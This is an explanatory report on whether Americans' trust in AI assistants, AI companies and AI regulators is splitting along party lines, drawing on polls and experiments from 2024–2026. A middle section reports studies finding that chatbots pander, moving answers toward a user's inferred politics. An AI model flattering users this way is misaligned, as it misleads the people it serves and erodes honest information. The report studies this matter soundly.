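# Is Trust in AI Assistants Dividing by Political Party, and What Would That Mean for Oversight?

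## What it means for trust in AI to divide by party

AI assistants, or chatbots, are programs such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that answer questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text. People consult them about health, work and public affairs, and politicians in the United States have begun to argue over their political leanings. President Donald Trump has called AI "woke" and issued an executive order on the subject. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, blames "woke" training data for a left-wing bias in AI. On the left, a campaign called QuitGPT urges people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, see such episodes as signs that a period of low politicisation is ending, although most people in their control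 group did not yet have a strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics.

Whether ordinary Republicans and Democrats have followed the politicians depends first on what they trust or distrust. There are at least four possibilities, which commentary often conflates. People can trust an assistant's answers, believing, for example, that ChatGPT is right about tariffs or vaccines. They can trust the company behind the assistant, such as OpenAI, to behave honestly. They can trust the researchers who test assistants and the studies those researchers publish, where the partisan split over climate science is the obvious precedent. And they can trust the government bodies that regulate AI.

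A partisan gap in trust in AI assistants does not imply a gap in trust in the companies that make them, the researchers who test them or the agencies that regulate them. A Democrat might rely on ChatGPT for tax questions, dislike OpenAI's executives, believe the university researchers who test the model and distrust a federal agency under Trump. A Republican might rely on it for the same questions and disagree about everything else. Which party trusts a regulator more could change when the White House changes hands, even if nobody's view of the technology does. The gap also varies by company. Axios (2026) reported a 12-point difference between the parties in OpenAI's reputation score and a 1-point difference for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

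### Gaps and sorting

A partisan gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of Republicans and Democrats who give a particular survey answer. Political sorting of trust is a broader term that applies whenever people's party or ideology predicts which AI systems or overseers they trust. One form, sorting by brand, occurs when the parties trust different assistants. It can leave the average gap at zero, as the invented figures below illustrate.

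| Share who trust it (invented) | Assistant A | Assistant B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Democrats | 30% | 60% | 45% |
| Gap (Republicans minus Democrats) | +30 | −30 | 0 |

The parties rank the two products in opposite order and disagree only about brand, which a poll that published only the last column would hide. Subtracting one gap from the other gives a rough measure of this disagreement, 30 − (−30) = 60 points. If Republicans trusted both assistants at 50% and Democrats trusted both at 40%, the average gap would be 10 points and this measure would be zero. Party would then still predict trust, but not the choice between A and B.

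Trust in the invented example is fully sorted in direction, but individuals remain hard to predict. With equal numbers in each party, 45% of people trust A, so someone guessing whether a stranger trusts A does best by always guessing "no", and will be right 55% of the time. Knowing the stranger's party raises that to 65% overall, with 60% for Republicans and 70% for Democrats.

A question about "AI chatbots" may mostly measure opinions of ChatGPT, since real respondents probably don't average their opinions of different brands. In Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 44% of adults used ChatGPT and 8% used Grok.

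### Three ways to measure trust

Researchers who study how people interact with machines distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a choice. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) repeats the field's warning against using dependence on a system as a measure of its trustworthiness. Studies of partisanship and AI measure the trust people state in surveys, the assistants they use, and how their beliefs change after they read an answer, but each of these measures can mislead.

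Stated trust is the easiest kind of trust to measure, but respondents can use the question to register a view of Musk or Trump, and their answers may tell us little about what they do when they next need advice. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot they had instructed to take the participant's side. Some participants saw a banner warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations depending on the measure and the wording. It did not reliably change how right they thought they were, or how willing they were to apologise and make amends. So if Republicans report less trust in an assistant than Democrats do, it doesn't follow that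 the assistant influences them less.

Use is observable behaviour, but it is an imperfect measure of trust. People use the assistant their employer pays for, or one that comes with a service they already have, as Grok does on the social network X. They also accept advice from systems they have reservations about, a pattern that *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes in earlier research. Use and stated trust are still related. In a British survey, *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), use was the strongest predictor of trusting the information that language models produce. This doesn't show whether people use these systems because they trust them or come to trust them through use, and a partisan difference could begin with either use or trust.

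Belief change may be an unreliable measure of trust, although it looks like the most direct one, since someone who adopts an answer has in some sense trusted it. In one experiment from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants had four conversations with an assistant that was either always right or always wrong. In a fifth, it argued against an answer that they had got right and felt sure of. When the experimenters revealed the correct answer after each conversation, 67% of the people with the reliable assistant gave way, compared with 21% of those with the unreliable one. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance. Fluent argument can evidently persuade people even when its source has done nothing to earn their trust, and on most political questions nobody reveals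 the right answer afterwards.

### Why the parties might come to trust different assistants

Three processes could produce sorting: cues from political leaders, motivated reasoning, and real differences between the models' answers. They would lead to different results in a simple test in which people rate answers first with the assistant's name hidden and then with it shown.

A political leader's cue is a signal from a politician or other prominent figure about which side a product, institution or policy belongs to. Most people don't have time to check an assistant's answers on tariffs, so they rely on the judgement of someone whose politics they share. The cue affects source credibility, which is how knowledgeable and fair a listener thinks the source of a message is. Calling ChatGPT woke mainly attacks its fairness, and some evidence suggests that suspicion about a chatbot's purpose matters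 more than the fact that it is a machine. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), labelling a chatbot as AI made no appreciable difference to its influence on people's policy views (support rose 13.1 points on a 100-point scale with the label and 12.6 without), but disclosing its persuasive intent reduced persuasion.

If cues cause the partisan gap in trust, then for the same text the gap should appear when readers see the AI's brand and disappear when the brand is hidden. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes a similar experiment by Hanel and colleagues (2018). Democrats and Republicans agreed more with uncontroversial aphorisms when the researchers credited them to a politician from the reader's own party, and less when they credited the same aphorisms to the other side.

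Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether it suits one's side rather than by its quality. It can divide readers even when the brand is hidden, because they can still see an answer's conclusion. If it does, Republicans would overrate an answer that favours tax cuts and Democrats would underrate it, whichever model wrote it. An assistant that pleased each party equally often would show no overall gap between the parties' ratings. When the brand is visible, readers who associate it with the other party have a reason to look for faults they would otherwise overlook.

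How strongly party affects trust in AI is still unclear. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025), people rated news headlines labeled with ChatGPT's verdict on their accuracy. Participants' politics altered the effect of the verdicts, but the verdicts mattered far more. When ChatGPT rated a headline inaccurate, people marked it down sharply even if it favored their own side.

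The remaining possibility is that the assistants give different answers and each party prefers those closer to its views. In that case, a partisan gap should appear even when the assistants' names are hidden, and it should persist across questions for the same assistant. Showing the names should add little to the gap. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that they had changed little as Washington's politics shifted, with Grok the noticeable exception. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the hidden-name test on a large scale in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*.

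A consistent gap in a hidden-name test shows that the texts differ in some way that partisans notice, but it doesn't show that they are inaccurate. Perceived slant, the political direction that readers see in an answer, may not reflect the answer's accuracy.

Assistants also adapt their answers to the user. *AI Pandering* (2026) used simulated users with different political personas and found that ChatGPT and Grok moved towards the user's starting view in 60 to 90% of conversations. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) held the search results fixed and changed only the memory an AI agent had of its user. A note that the user was a Republican shifted the sources the agent cited to the right. The adaptation may be stronger for conservatives. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), a hint that the user was conservative moved answers to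 the right about eight times as far as a progressive hint moved them to the left. A Republican and a Democrat who both trust ChatGPT may therefore be trusting different answers. An experiment that gives everyone the same text controls for this difference but cannot measure its effect on trust.

The effect of the label in this test is the gap with the name shown minus the gap with it hidden. Cues and motivated reasoning can both contribute to that effect, and separating them takes evidence on how people respond. DiGiuseppe and Robison reason that people who use credibility as a shortcut should discount a suspect assistant and write little in reply, whereas motivated reasoners should argue back.

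### How looking political costs trust

An institution may also lose trust by appearing political, whichever side it favours. Clark, Isch and colleagues (2023), in *Politicization Undermines Trust in Institutions, Even Among the Ideologically Aligned Public*, surveyed 621 Americans about 40 institutions, from firefighters to Congress. Participants rated how trustworthy each one was, what mix of liberals and conservatives it contained, and how much political values affected its work, which the researchers call perceived politicisation. Across the institutions, perceived politicisation correlated with trust at −0.76. The political mix by itself was barely related to trust, though people trusted institutions more when they saw the staff as leaning their way. Participants' own ideology predicted trust in 26 of the 40 institutions; liberals trusted some of these more, and conservatives others.

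The correlation could run the other way, since people may call an institution political because they already dislike it. To test this, the researchers invented an association of park rangers and told some participants that it had endorsed Donald Trump or Joe Biden. Participants then chose which of three organisations should receive a $100 donation. With no endorsement, 72.5% of Trump supporters and 63.5% of Biden supporters chose the rangers. After a Trump endorsement, the figures were 54.1% and 12.6%; after a Biden endorsement, they were 33.3% and 52.3%. Support fell in each camp even when the rangers endorsed its own candidate, and fell much further when they endorsed the other. A general loss of trust and a partisan division can therefore occur together. The Trump endorsement reduced support for the rangers in both camps and widened the gap between them from 9 points to more than 41.

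Clark and colleagues suggest that people may mind an endorsement even of their own candidate because they object to an institution using its influence for a political agenda, or because they think its ordinary work is too important to risk alienating half the public. Trust also fell in park rangers generally, and in a parallel experiment a politicised economists' society reduced trust in economists as a profession. Announcing measures to keep politics out of the society's research did not raise trust in it. If the pattern carries over to AI, one company's political entanglements could reduce trust in its competitors, and a promise of neutrality may do little to restore it. Whether it carries over is quite uncertain, because people can try an assistant for themselves every day, while few have dealings with an association of park rangers.

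Other research focuses more on which side an institution is on. In *Explaining polarized trust in scientists*, Altenmuller et al. (2024) propose that people's trust in scientists depends on how closely the scientists' perceived ideology matches their own. *Presidential Candidate Endorsements by Scientific Journal Decrease Trust in Science* reports three experiments with 6,281 participants, in which reading about journals' support for Democratic candidates lowered trust in science mainly among moderates and conservatives. When an institution takes a side, trust seems to fall consistently among opponents, while the loss among allies seems to vary by institution.

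Sorting by brand also requires people who abandon one source to trust a rival more. Dawson, Bista and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is trust a zero-sum game?* with 2,951 participants, who read that a health agency, an alternative news outlet or a neutral source had made a serious error. Trust fell in the source that erred, and in several cases in all the sources, but trust in competitors did not rise. Yet the more participants saw a source as politicised, the less they trusted it and the more they trusted its competitors. This second result is only a correlation, but it hints that a reputation for partisanship could lead users to switch to another assistant, while a reputation for mistakes would only make them trust their current one less.

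### How to tell whether sorting is growing

A single poll can show that trust in AI differs by party. To show that the gap is growing, pollsters have to ask comparable samples the same question at least twice. The wording has to match because "Do you trust AI?" and "Do you trust information from chatbots?" will get different answers even in the same week. Following the same individuals also helps, because if people who are wary of AI join the Democratic Party for other reasons, the gap will widen even though nobody has changed their mind about AI.

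The questions must name brands, which is expensive because it takes a large survey to reach enough users of a less popular one. If 8% of a sample of 1,000 adults used Grok, the rate Pew found, and those users were evenly split between the parties, there would be only 40 in each. The margin of error would be about 15 points either way for each party's figure and about 22 for the gap between them. Company reputations are easier to track, since people can have an opinion of a company without using its products. The Harris Poll repeats its company ratings, so Axios could report that OpenAI's 12-point gap had been one point in 2024. But each company's score is based on about 325 respondents, with fewer from each party, so small changes mean little.

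Surveys cannot establish what causes the partisan gap in trust. To find out, researchers would need to assign brand names at random to the same set of answers, then repeat the experiment with the same texts a year or two later. If the names had a larger effect the second time, that would mean the names themselves had become more partisan. If their effect held steady while the gap in stated trust grew, researchers would need to examine the answers that each party's supporters actually receive.

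## What national polls show from 2024 to 2026

Republicans now trust AI for political information slightly more than Democrats do, and the gap is wider for trust in the companies that build it. Since 2024, Republicans have also overtaken Democrats in confidence that the US government can regulate AI. Democrats, however, use AI more at work.

### Trust in answers

From June 1 to 4, 2026, Noble Predictive Insights, polling for the news site The Center Square, asked 2,585 voters how much they trusted AI to provide accurate and unbiased information about politics and current events. According to Power 107's *Poll: Most Americans don't trust AI for news*, 57% trusted it "not very much" or "not at all". Among Republicans, 39% trusted it, compared with 34% of Democrats and 28% of independents who lean towards neither party. The article reports that these respondents all trusted AI "a great deal",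 but that would leave almost nobody between that answer and "not very much", so the percentages probably combine the top two answers.

The sample included 915 Republicans and 1,013 Democrats, so the gap between them has a margin of error of slightly more than 4 points, and weighting would increase that margin. A 5-point gap is therefore hard to distinguish from no gap. The difference by income was twice as large, as 42% of voters in households earning more than $100,000 trusted AI, compared with 32% of those in households earning less than $50,000.

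For *Views on AI in elections* (2026), Verasight asked 1,000 adults on March 6–16, 2026 how comfortable they would be using a chatbot to help decide which candidate to vote for in the midterm elections. Among Republicans, 59% were not comfortable, compared with 63% of Democrats and 67% of independents. If each group made up a third of the sample, the margin of error on the 4-point gap between Republicans and Democrats would be about 7 points.

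The polling firm Change Research asked 1,892 registered voters on May 5–10 which sources they would use to learn about candidates. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that 54% of Republicans, 60% of Democrats and 68% of independents said they were very unlikely to use a chatbot.

Republicans were slightly more trusting or more willing than Democrats in all three polls, by 4 to 6 points. Any one of these gaps could be mostly chance, but since all three run in the same direction, a small real difference is the most likely explanation. Independents were the most wary group each time, and in two of the polls the gap between independents and Democrats was larger than the gap between Democrats and Republicans. Whether people belong to a party seems to matter about as much as which party they belong to. The reason may have little to do with AI. When Change Research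 asked whether AI tools or the candidates themselves gave more accurate information about candidates, 56% of independents said neither did.

Each of these pollsters asked only once, so their figures can't show whether the parties are moving apart. For the public as a whole, the trend depends on how the question is worded. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 1,036 adults between July 29 and August 10, 2026. In its *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), 9% were highly confident that they could rely on the facts they got from AI, chatbots or search results, and 49% had little or no confidence. This was a slight improvement on 2024, according to the press release, AP-NORC (2026). Morning Consult, which asks people how much they trust AI "in general", found the opposite trend. In *The AI Trust Report*, Laughlin (2026) puts the share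 who do not trust it at all at 27% in August 2025 and 36% in May 2026. The two surveys cover different periods, but people could also find chatbots' answers a little more reliable than before and like AI less.

On general questions, too, Republicans are the more trusting party. In an Economist/YouGov poll of February 13–16, 2026, 35% of Americans trusted AI a fair amount or a great deal and 58% trusted it little or not at all. Republicans trusted it more than Democrats or independents did, but only a minority of each group trusted it (YouGov, 2026). *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (Navigator Research, 2026) found the public evenly divided by October on a looser question, with 46% viewing AI favourably and 45% unfavourably. Republicans were again more favourable than average.

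Many respondents have little experience to draw on when they answer such questions. Haner (2026) reports in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* that 65% of adults never got news from chatbots in August 2026, although the share who got news from them at least sometimes had risen from 9% to 15% in a year.

The small average gap may also hide larger differences between groups of liberals and conservatives. Chen, Deng and Ahmed (2026), in *Trust in ChatGPT for political information consumption*, related people's trust to how often they used ChatGPT, how threatening they found language models, and their ideology. People who felt more threatened trusted ChatGPT less, especially among liberals compared with conservatives. Frequent users trusted it more. Among liberals and moderates, the link between use and trust was strongest for those who felt most threatened, while conservatives'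 trust stayed fairly stable regardless of how threatened they felt. These are correlations, but they suggest that an equal rise in alarm about AI would lower liberals' trust more than conservatives', so a gap could open without any politician attacking a brand.

### Use of AI at work

The partisan gap in use runs in the opposite direction, with Democrats using AI at work more often than Republicans. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, analysed 34,749 responses from 17,369 American workers in the Gallup Workforce Panel in 2024 and 2025. Gallup asked, "How often do you use artificial intelligence in your role?" In the second quarter of 2024, 13.2% of Democrats and 9.6% of Republicans said they used it at least a few times a week. By the last quarter of 2025, the shares had risen to 27.8% and 22.5%.

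Democrats and Republicans do different jobs, and some jobs provide far more opportunities to use AI, so Democrats' more frequent use doesn't necessarily mean they are keener on the technology. Bloom and Makridis therefore compared Democrats with Republicans who were similar in other respects. The table shows how much more likely Democrats were to be frequent users in each comparison.

| Workers compared | Democrats minus Republicans, in points |
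|---|---|
| All workers surveyed in the same quarter | +4.8 |
| Same age, sex, race and family situation | +4.1 |
| Same level of education | +0.8 |
| Same broad occupation | +1.6 |
| Same industry | +2.3 |
| Same on all of these | −2.1 |

The paper's figures show that education explains most of the gap between Democrats and Republicans in frequent AI use. In the sample, 57% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans had a college degree. Among people of the same party, graduates were 16.2 points more likely to use AI often than workers with no college education. Democrats' 27-point lead in degrees therefore adds about 4.4 points to the gap (0.27 × 16.2). Workers with some college education but no degree were 5.3 points more likely to use AI often than those with none, but their share was 7 points smaller among Democrats, which reduces the gap by 0.4. Education alone would thus produce a gap of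 4.0 points, even if party had no influence on AI use. Subtracting that from the original 4.8 leaves the 0.8 in the table, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

With every control in place, including education, type of job and industry, the gap reverses slightly in Republicans' favour. Employers also matter, since 44% of the Democrats worked for organisations that had integrated AI tools, compared with 35% of the Republicans.

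Party still helps to predict who uses AI at work, so this is political sorting in the broad sense, though politics may not have caused it. Gallup did not ask which assistant people used, and its definition of AI covered any computer that does or enhances a task a person would normally perform. The result is therefore little evidence of whether a Republican would avoid ChatGPT at home.

Bloom and Makridis's method is also worth applying to trust. The parties' makeup might be expected to make Democrats more trusting of AI, since college graduates trust it more than other people do in both the Noble and the Morning Consult polls. If Democrats still trust it less, education can't be the reason.

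### Trust in AI companies

The strongest evidence of a new gap comes from Pew, which asked the same question before and after the change of president about how much confidence people have in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 59% had not too much confidence or none in a survey of 5,119 adults on February 17–23, 2026, the same share as in August 2024. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that over the same period, that share fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats.

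The gap between the parties had grown from 1 point to 12. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it, which gives a sample of about 2,300 Republicans and 2,600 Democrats. The margin of error on the gap is roughly 3 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Still, most people in both parties lack confidence in the companies.

Morning Consult asks people whether they trust a brand to do the right thing, and defines net trust as the share who trust it minus the share who distrust it. Across ten AI brands, average net trust in March and April 2026 was 18.8 points among Republicans, 10.9 among Democrats and 5.9 among independents. Among Democrats, it fell from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 by April, while among Republicans it stayed near 18. Laughlin describes the resulting gap as the widest in the company's tracking.

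The parties' demographic makeup explains the gap in use, but education and sex do not appear to explain the gap in trust. Morning Consult's net trust is 9.6 points higher among college graduates than among other adults, and 6.9 points higher among men than among women. Based on the shares of graduates and men in the Gallup panel, education should raise Democrats' net trust by about 2.6 points relative to Republicans', and sex should lower it by about 1 point. Together, these differences should make Democrats slightly more trusting than Republicans, but they are about 8 points less trusting. This estimate is rough because the Gallup panel covers only workers and the calculation ignores age and income. Age could account for some of the difference, since Gen Z is the least trusting generation in Morning Consult's data and leans Democratic.

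An average across ten brands can also hide a pattern in which each party trusts different brands. In the year to April 2026, net trust in Google's Gemini rose by 6 points among all adults and net trust in Musk's xAI fell by 5.5, so the public does distinguish between them. But in Morning Consult's data, 44% of adults had no opinion of OpenAI, 73% had none of Anthropic and 80% had none of xAI. If only 20% of people have an opinion of a brand, its net trust must lie between −20 and +20, and the gap between the parties will look smaller than it is among people who know the brand.

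The Axios Harris poll avoids this problem by asking people to rate only companies they are familiar with. It comes closer than the other polls to measuring trust in each brand, but its reputation score covers more than trust and applies to the company, not its assistant's answers. OpenAI's partisan gap grew from 1 to 12 points in two years, which closely fits Pew's result. John Gerzema, The Harris Poll's chief executive, told Axios that every AI firm except Anthropic had "shifted to the right." The companies with narrower gaps also tended to have better reputations overall. Anthropic ranked 15th of the 100 companies, and OpenAI ranked 68th.

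Anthropic's 1-point gap reflects only people who know the company, and they are not a cross-section of each party. For *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) showed 2,187 registered voters a list of companies in March 2026. Only 47% had heard of Anthropic, compared with 74% for OpenAI, and Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans to have heard of it. Fewer than 2% claimed to know Moros, a made-up company, so people were not ticking every box. The Republicans who knew Anthropic well enough to rate it may have been unusually interested in technology, and Republicans who learn of it later may judge it differently.

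The Harris Poll attributes Democrats' falling confidence largely to fears about jobs, economic disruption and concentrated power, and Republicans' rising confidence partly to the administration's embrace of AI. As evidence on jobs, it reports that 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages. Bloom and Makridis found a much smaller gap in a Gallup survey of workers, where 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans thought it likely that technology or AI would eliminate their job within five years. That difference could be chance. Democrats may worry more about pay and prospects without expecting to lose their jobs. Alternatively, answers to the Harris question about careers may reflect people's general opinion of AI, in which case they are another measure of the partisan gap and don't explain it.

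### Anthropic's dispute with the administration and the QuitGPT campaign

In early 2026, two American AI companies became publicly associated with politics at almost the same time. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to allow the military broader use of Claude or lose a $200 million contract. According to Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), Anthropic refused to drop its bans on the military using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

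Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, posted that the Pentagon would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions, and undersecretary Emil Michael accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of having a "God-complex", according to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026). These public attacks are clear examples of cues from political leaders, but they didn't divide opinion purely along party lines. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted a fellow at the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute who applauded Anthropic for standing up to the government.

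OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified systems in Anthropic's place. Activists had already started the QuitGPT boycott campaign in January, after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump fundraising group. The campaign later added OpenAI's government contracts to its reasons, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. After the Pentagon deal, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% and its downloads fell by 13%, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (2026), and Claude became the most downloaded app in the country.

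This looks like what sorting by brand would require, since people left one assistant for political reasons and took up a rival. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) notes that users on social media cited Brockman's donation as a reason for leaving. But app stores don't record users' party, and a spike in uninstalls shows a change in the daily rate, not how many users left. ChatGPT remained just behind Claude in the download charts. QuitGPT's organisers claim 2.5 million signatures. Even if each came from a different American adult who used ChatGPT, they would make up about 2% of such users, based on Pew's estimate that 44% of adults use it. In the same Pew survey, completed days before the boycott took off, 6% of adults used Claude.

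Polls on the dispute show the parties much further apart than they are on AI in general. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a memo from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), reports a Morning Consult survey of 1,976 adults. The first three rows below come from that memo, and the last comes from the Change Research poll of 1,541 registered voters.

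| View | Date in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies may limit how others use their technology, even against the government's wishes | February 25 | 73% | 65% | 8 |
| Companies may ban uses such as autonomous weapons, even if the military then lacks full access | February 25 | 58% | 43% | 15 |
| Penalising Anthropic is government overreach (people aware of the dispute) | February 25 | 57% | 39% | 18 |
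| Sides with Anthropic, not with Hegseth and his department | March 8–12 | 78% | 14% | 64 |

The partisan gap is wider when pollsters ask about a named company than about a principle, and widest when they ask about a named member of Trump's cabinet. Among Republicans who knew of the dispute in February, 44% thought the penalties were necessary for national security, 39% called them overreach and 16% were unsure. Two weeks later, when Change Research asked voters to choose between Anthropic and Hegseth, 62% of Republicans chose Hegseth.

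Cues from political leaders would produce this pattern, but the polls also differed in other ways. The later poll came from a different firm, sampled registered voters and followed the Pentagon's formal action against Anthropic. A Republican may also believe that the military should decide how to use what it buys, whoever runs the Pentagon. To isolate the effect of the cue, a pollster would have to ask the same sample the same question, varying only whether it named Hegseth.

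Taking Anthropic's side over weapons is also different from trusting the company or Claude in general. The best evidence on Anthropic's reputation is its 1-point gap in the Axios Harris poll, but most of those interviews, conducted between February 13 and March 3, took place before the dispute peaked. Repeating the poll in 2027 would show whether the cues had a lasting effect on the company's reputation.

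The parties had begun to divide over AI companies before most people could have heard of the Anthropic dispute or QuitGPT, so neither can have started the wider gap. Pew finished its interviews on February 23, four days before Anthropic's deadline expired, and Democrats' trust in the ten brands in Morning Consult's polling had been falling since the previous October.

### Trust in the government as a regulator

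Democrats are now more likely than Republicans to lack confidence in the US government to regulate AI, a reversal since 2024. Pew asked the same people how much confidence they had in the government to regulate AI effectively. In August 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or none. By February 2026, the shares were 61% and 74%. The 20-point rise among Democrats accounted for more than two-thirds of the change in the gap between the parties. Because the parties moved in opposite directions, the overall share rose only from 62% to 67%.

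An obvious explanation is that people trust a regulator when their own party holds the White House. Joe Biden was president during the first survey and Trump during the second. But with only two surveys, anything else that changed between them could explain the result equally well. AP-NORC has a longer series on a related question, how much people trust information about the government from federal agencies. The table shows the share with at least a moderate amount of trust.

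| Survey | President | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Trump | 48% | 35% | 56% |
| July–August 2024 | Biden | 26% | 37% | 72% |
| July–August 2026 | Trump | 49% | 41% | 41% |

Republicans' trust fell by nearly half under Biden and returned to its old level under Trump, almost exactly as the explanation predicts. Democrats fit it less well. In 2020, with Trump in office, they trusted agencies at least as much as Republicans did. Their trust rose under Biden, as predicted, but then fell well below its level in Trump's first term. About half of the fall since 2024 reversed the rise under Biden. The other half needs a different explanation, perhaps this administration's conduct or the changes it has made to the agencies. Trust among independents, who have no party to win or lose the White House, hardly changed.

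Republicans' partisan loyalty also has limits, even with their party in the White House. In the same 2026 survey, about six in ten Republicans, Democrats and independents alike had little or no trust in what the federal government says about vaccines. This was the only issue on which Fortune (2026) found no substantial partisan divide.

Democrats may instead have soured on AI itself and come to doubt that anyone can control it. According to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), the share of Democrats who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025. Most of that increase came while Biden was president, so that part can't be a reaction to Trump's return. The share of Republicans who felt this way fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025, to 50%.

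But Democrats' trust depends on the regulator. In March 2025 Pew asked 3,605 adults whether they trusted the United States, the European Union and China to regulate AI effectively. Among Democrats, 36% trusted the United States and 54% trusted the EU. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States and 33% trusted the EU. Since Democrats preferred the EU, they seem to doubt the American government under its present leadership rather than whether AI can be regulated at all. Most people in both parties distrusted China, including 73% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans.

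In March 2025, a majority of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI, and in February 2026, a majority lacked confidence in the US government to do so. Pew asked about "trust" in the country in the first survey and "confidence" in its government in the second, and offered different answer options, so the two results don't show that trust fell. When Pew repeated the confidence question, Republicans had become less sceptical.

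The own-party explanation therefore accounts for most of the change among Republicans and part of the change among Democrats. If it is right, the two parties will trade places again under the next Democratic president, which later polls can check. If they do, polls on public confidence in an AI regulator will partly reflect which party won the last election, and a regulator could lose much of its support after an election without having changed any of its rules.

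Polls about a government-run AI assistant measure trust in the government as well as trust in AI. The administration launched such an assistant on America.gov on September 29, 2026. It first contradicted Trump's claim to have won the 2020 election, then stopped answering some political questions, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). On October 5, YouGov's *How much, if at all, would you trust an AI chatbot* (2026) asked Americans how much they would trust a chatbot run by the federal government with questions about government services. A Democrat who relies on ChatGPT every day might refuse to use the federal chatbot because of who controls it, and a Republican who avoids chatbots might make an exception for this one. The AP-NORC series suggests that a partisan gap in trust in such a chatbot would reverse when the presidency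 changed parties, even if the underlying model stayed the same.

### Outside the United States

There is less evidence from other countries, and most of it covers whole populations rather than party supporters. Morning Consult tracks net trust in ChatGPT in 28 countries. In early 2026 it ranged from 80.4 points in Nigeria and 72.5 in India to 18.0 in the United States, 11.2 in Britain and 3.0 in Canada. The 8-point difference between American parties across ten brands is small compared with this 77-point spread between countries. Trust in ChatGPT had risen over the year in most of the countries where Morning Consult reported a trend, including Britain and Germany, but had fallen in the United States, Canada and Australia. American Democrats' growing distrust is therefore not part of a worldwide turn against AI, although the falls in Canada and Australia suggest that US party politics isn't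 the only influence.

In Britain, a June 2026 poll by Freshwater Strategy found that Labour voters were more likely than those of any other major party to use tools such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to City AM's *Labour voters lead AI adoption as public remains split on impact*. Two-thirds of all voters had used such tools, as had 82% of voters under 35. As in the United States, the main party of the left has the heavier users, and the demographic makeup of its supporters may again be the reason. A party with many young supporters would lead in use whatever its politics, and the published comparison does not adjust for age.

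Heavier AI use on the left may come with greater trust in Britain, but it doesn't in the United States. In the Freshwater poll, the most frequent users were consistently more optimistic about AI's impact, and in the earlier British survey, use was the strongest predictor of trusting what language models produce. If those relationships hold among Labour voters, Britain's centre-left would trust AI more than its opponents do. American Democrats use AI more at work than Republicans do but trust it less.

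## How Republicans and Democrats rate AI answers when the brand is hidden

Polls about AI companies can't separate what people think of an assistant's answers from what they have heard about its maker. In 2025, political scientists Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University avoided this problem by showing Americans answers to political questions without revealing which model had written them. Both Republicans and Democrats judged that nearly all the models leaned left, though Republicans saw a stronger lean.

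### How the study worked

The researchers put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. The questions included whether the federal minimum wage should rise significantly or stay at its current level, and whether the United States should enact more tariffs on foreign goods (Shibu, 2025, *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models*). Other topics included gun control, school vouchers and whether Russia is an ally. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that other researchers had given models political quizzes, and that Hall wanted answers closer to what typical users might see. The team also asked participants what else they would ask a model, and added some of their suggestions.

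Next, 10,007 Americans compared the unlabelled answers two at a time. Grimmer explained in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that participants said which answer in each pair was more biased, or whether both or neither were, and then gave the direction of the bias. They made 180,126 judgments, or 18 each. Comparison suits the subject because readers can often tell which of two answers about gun control leans further, even though nobody can point to an objectively unslanted one.

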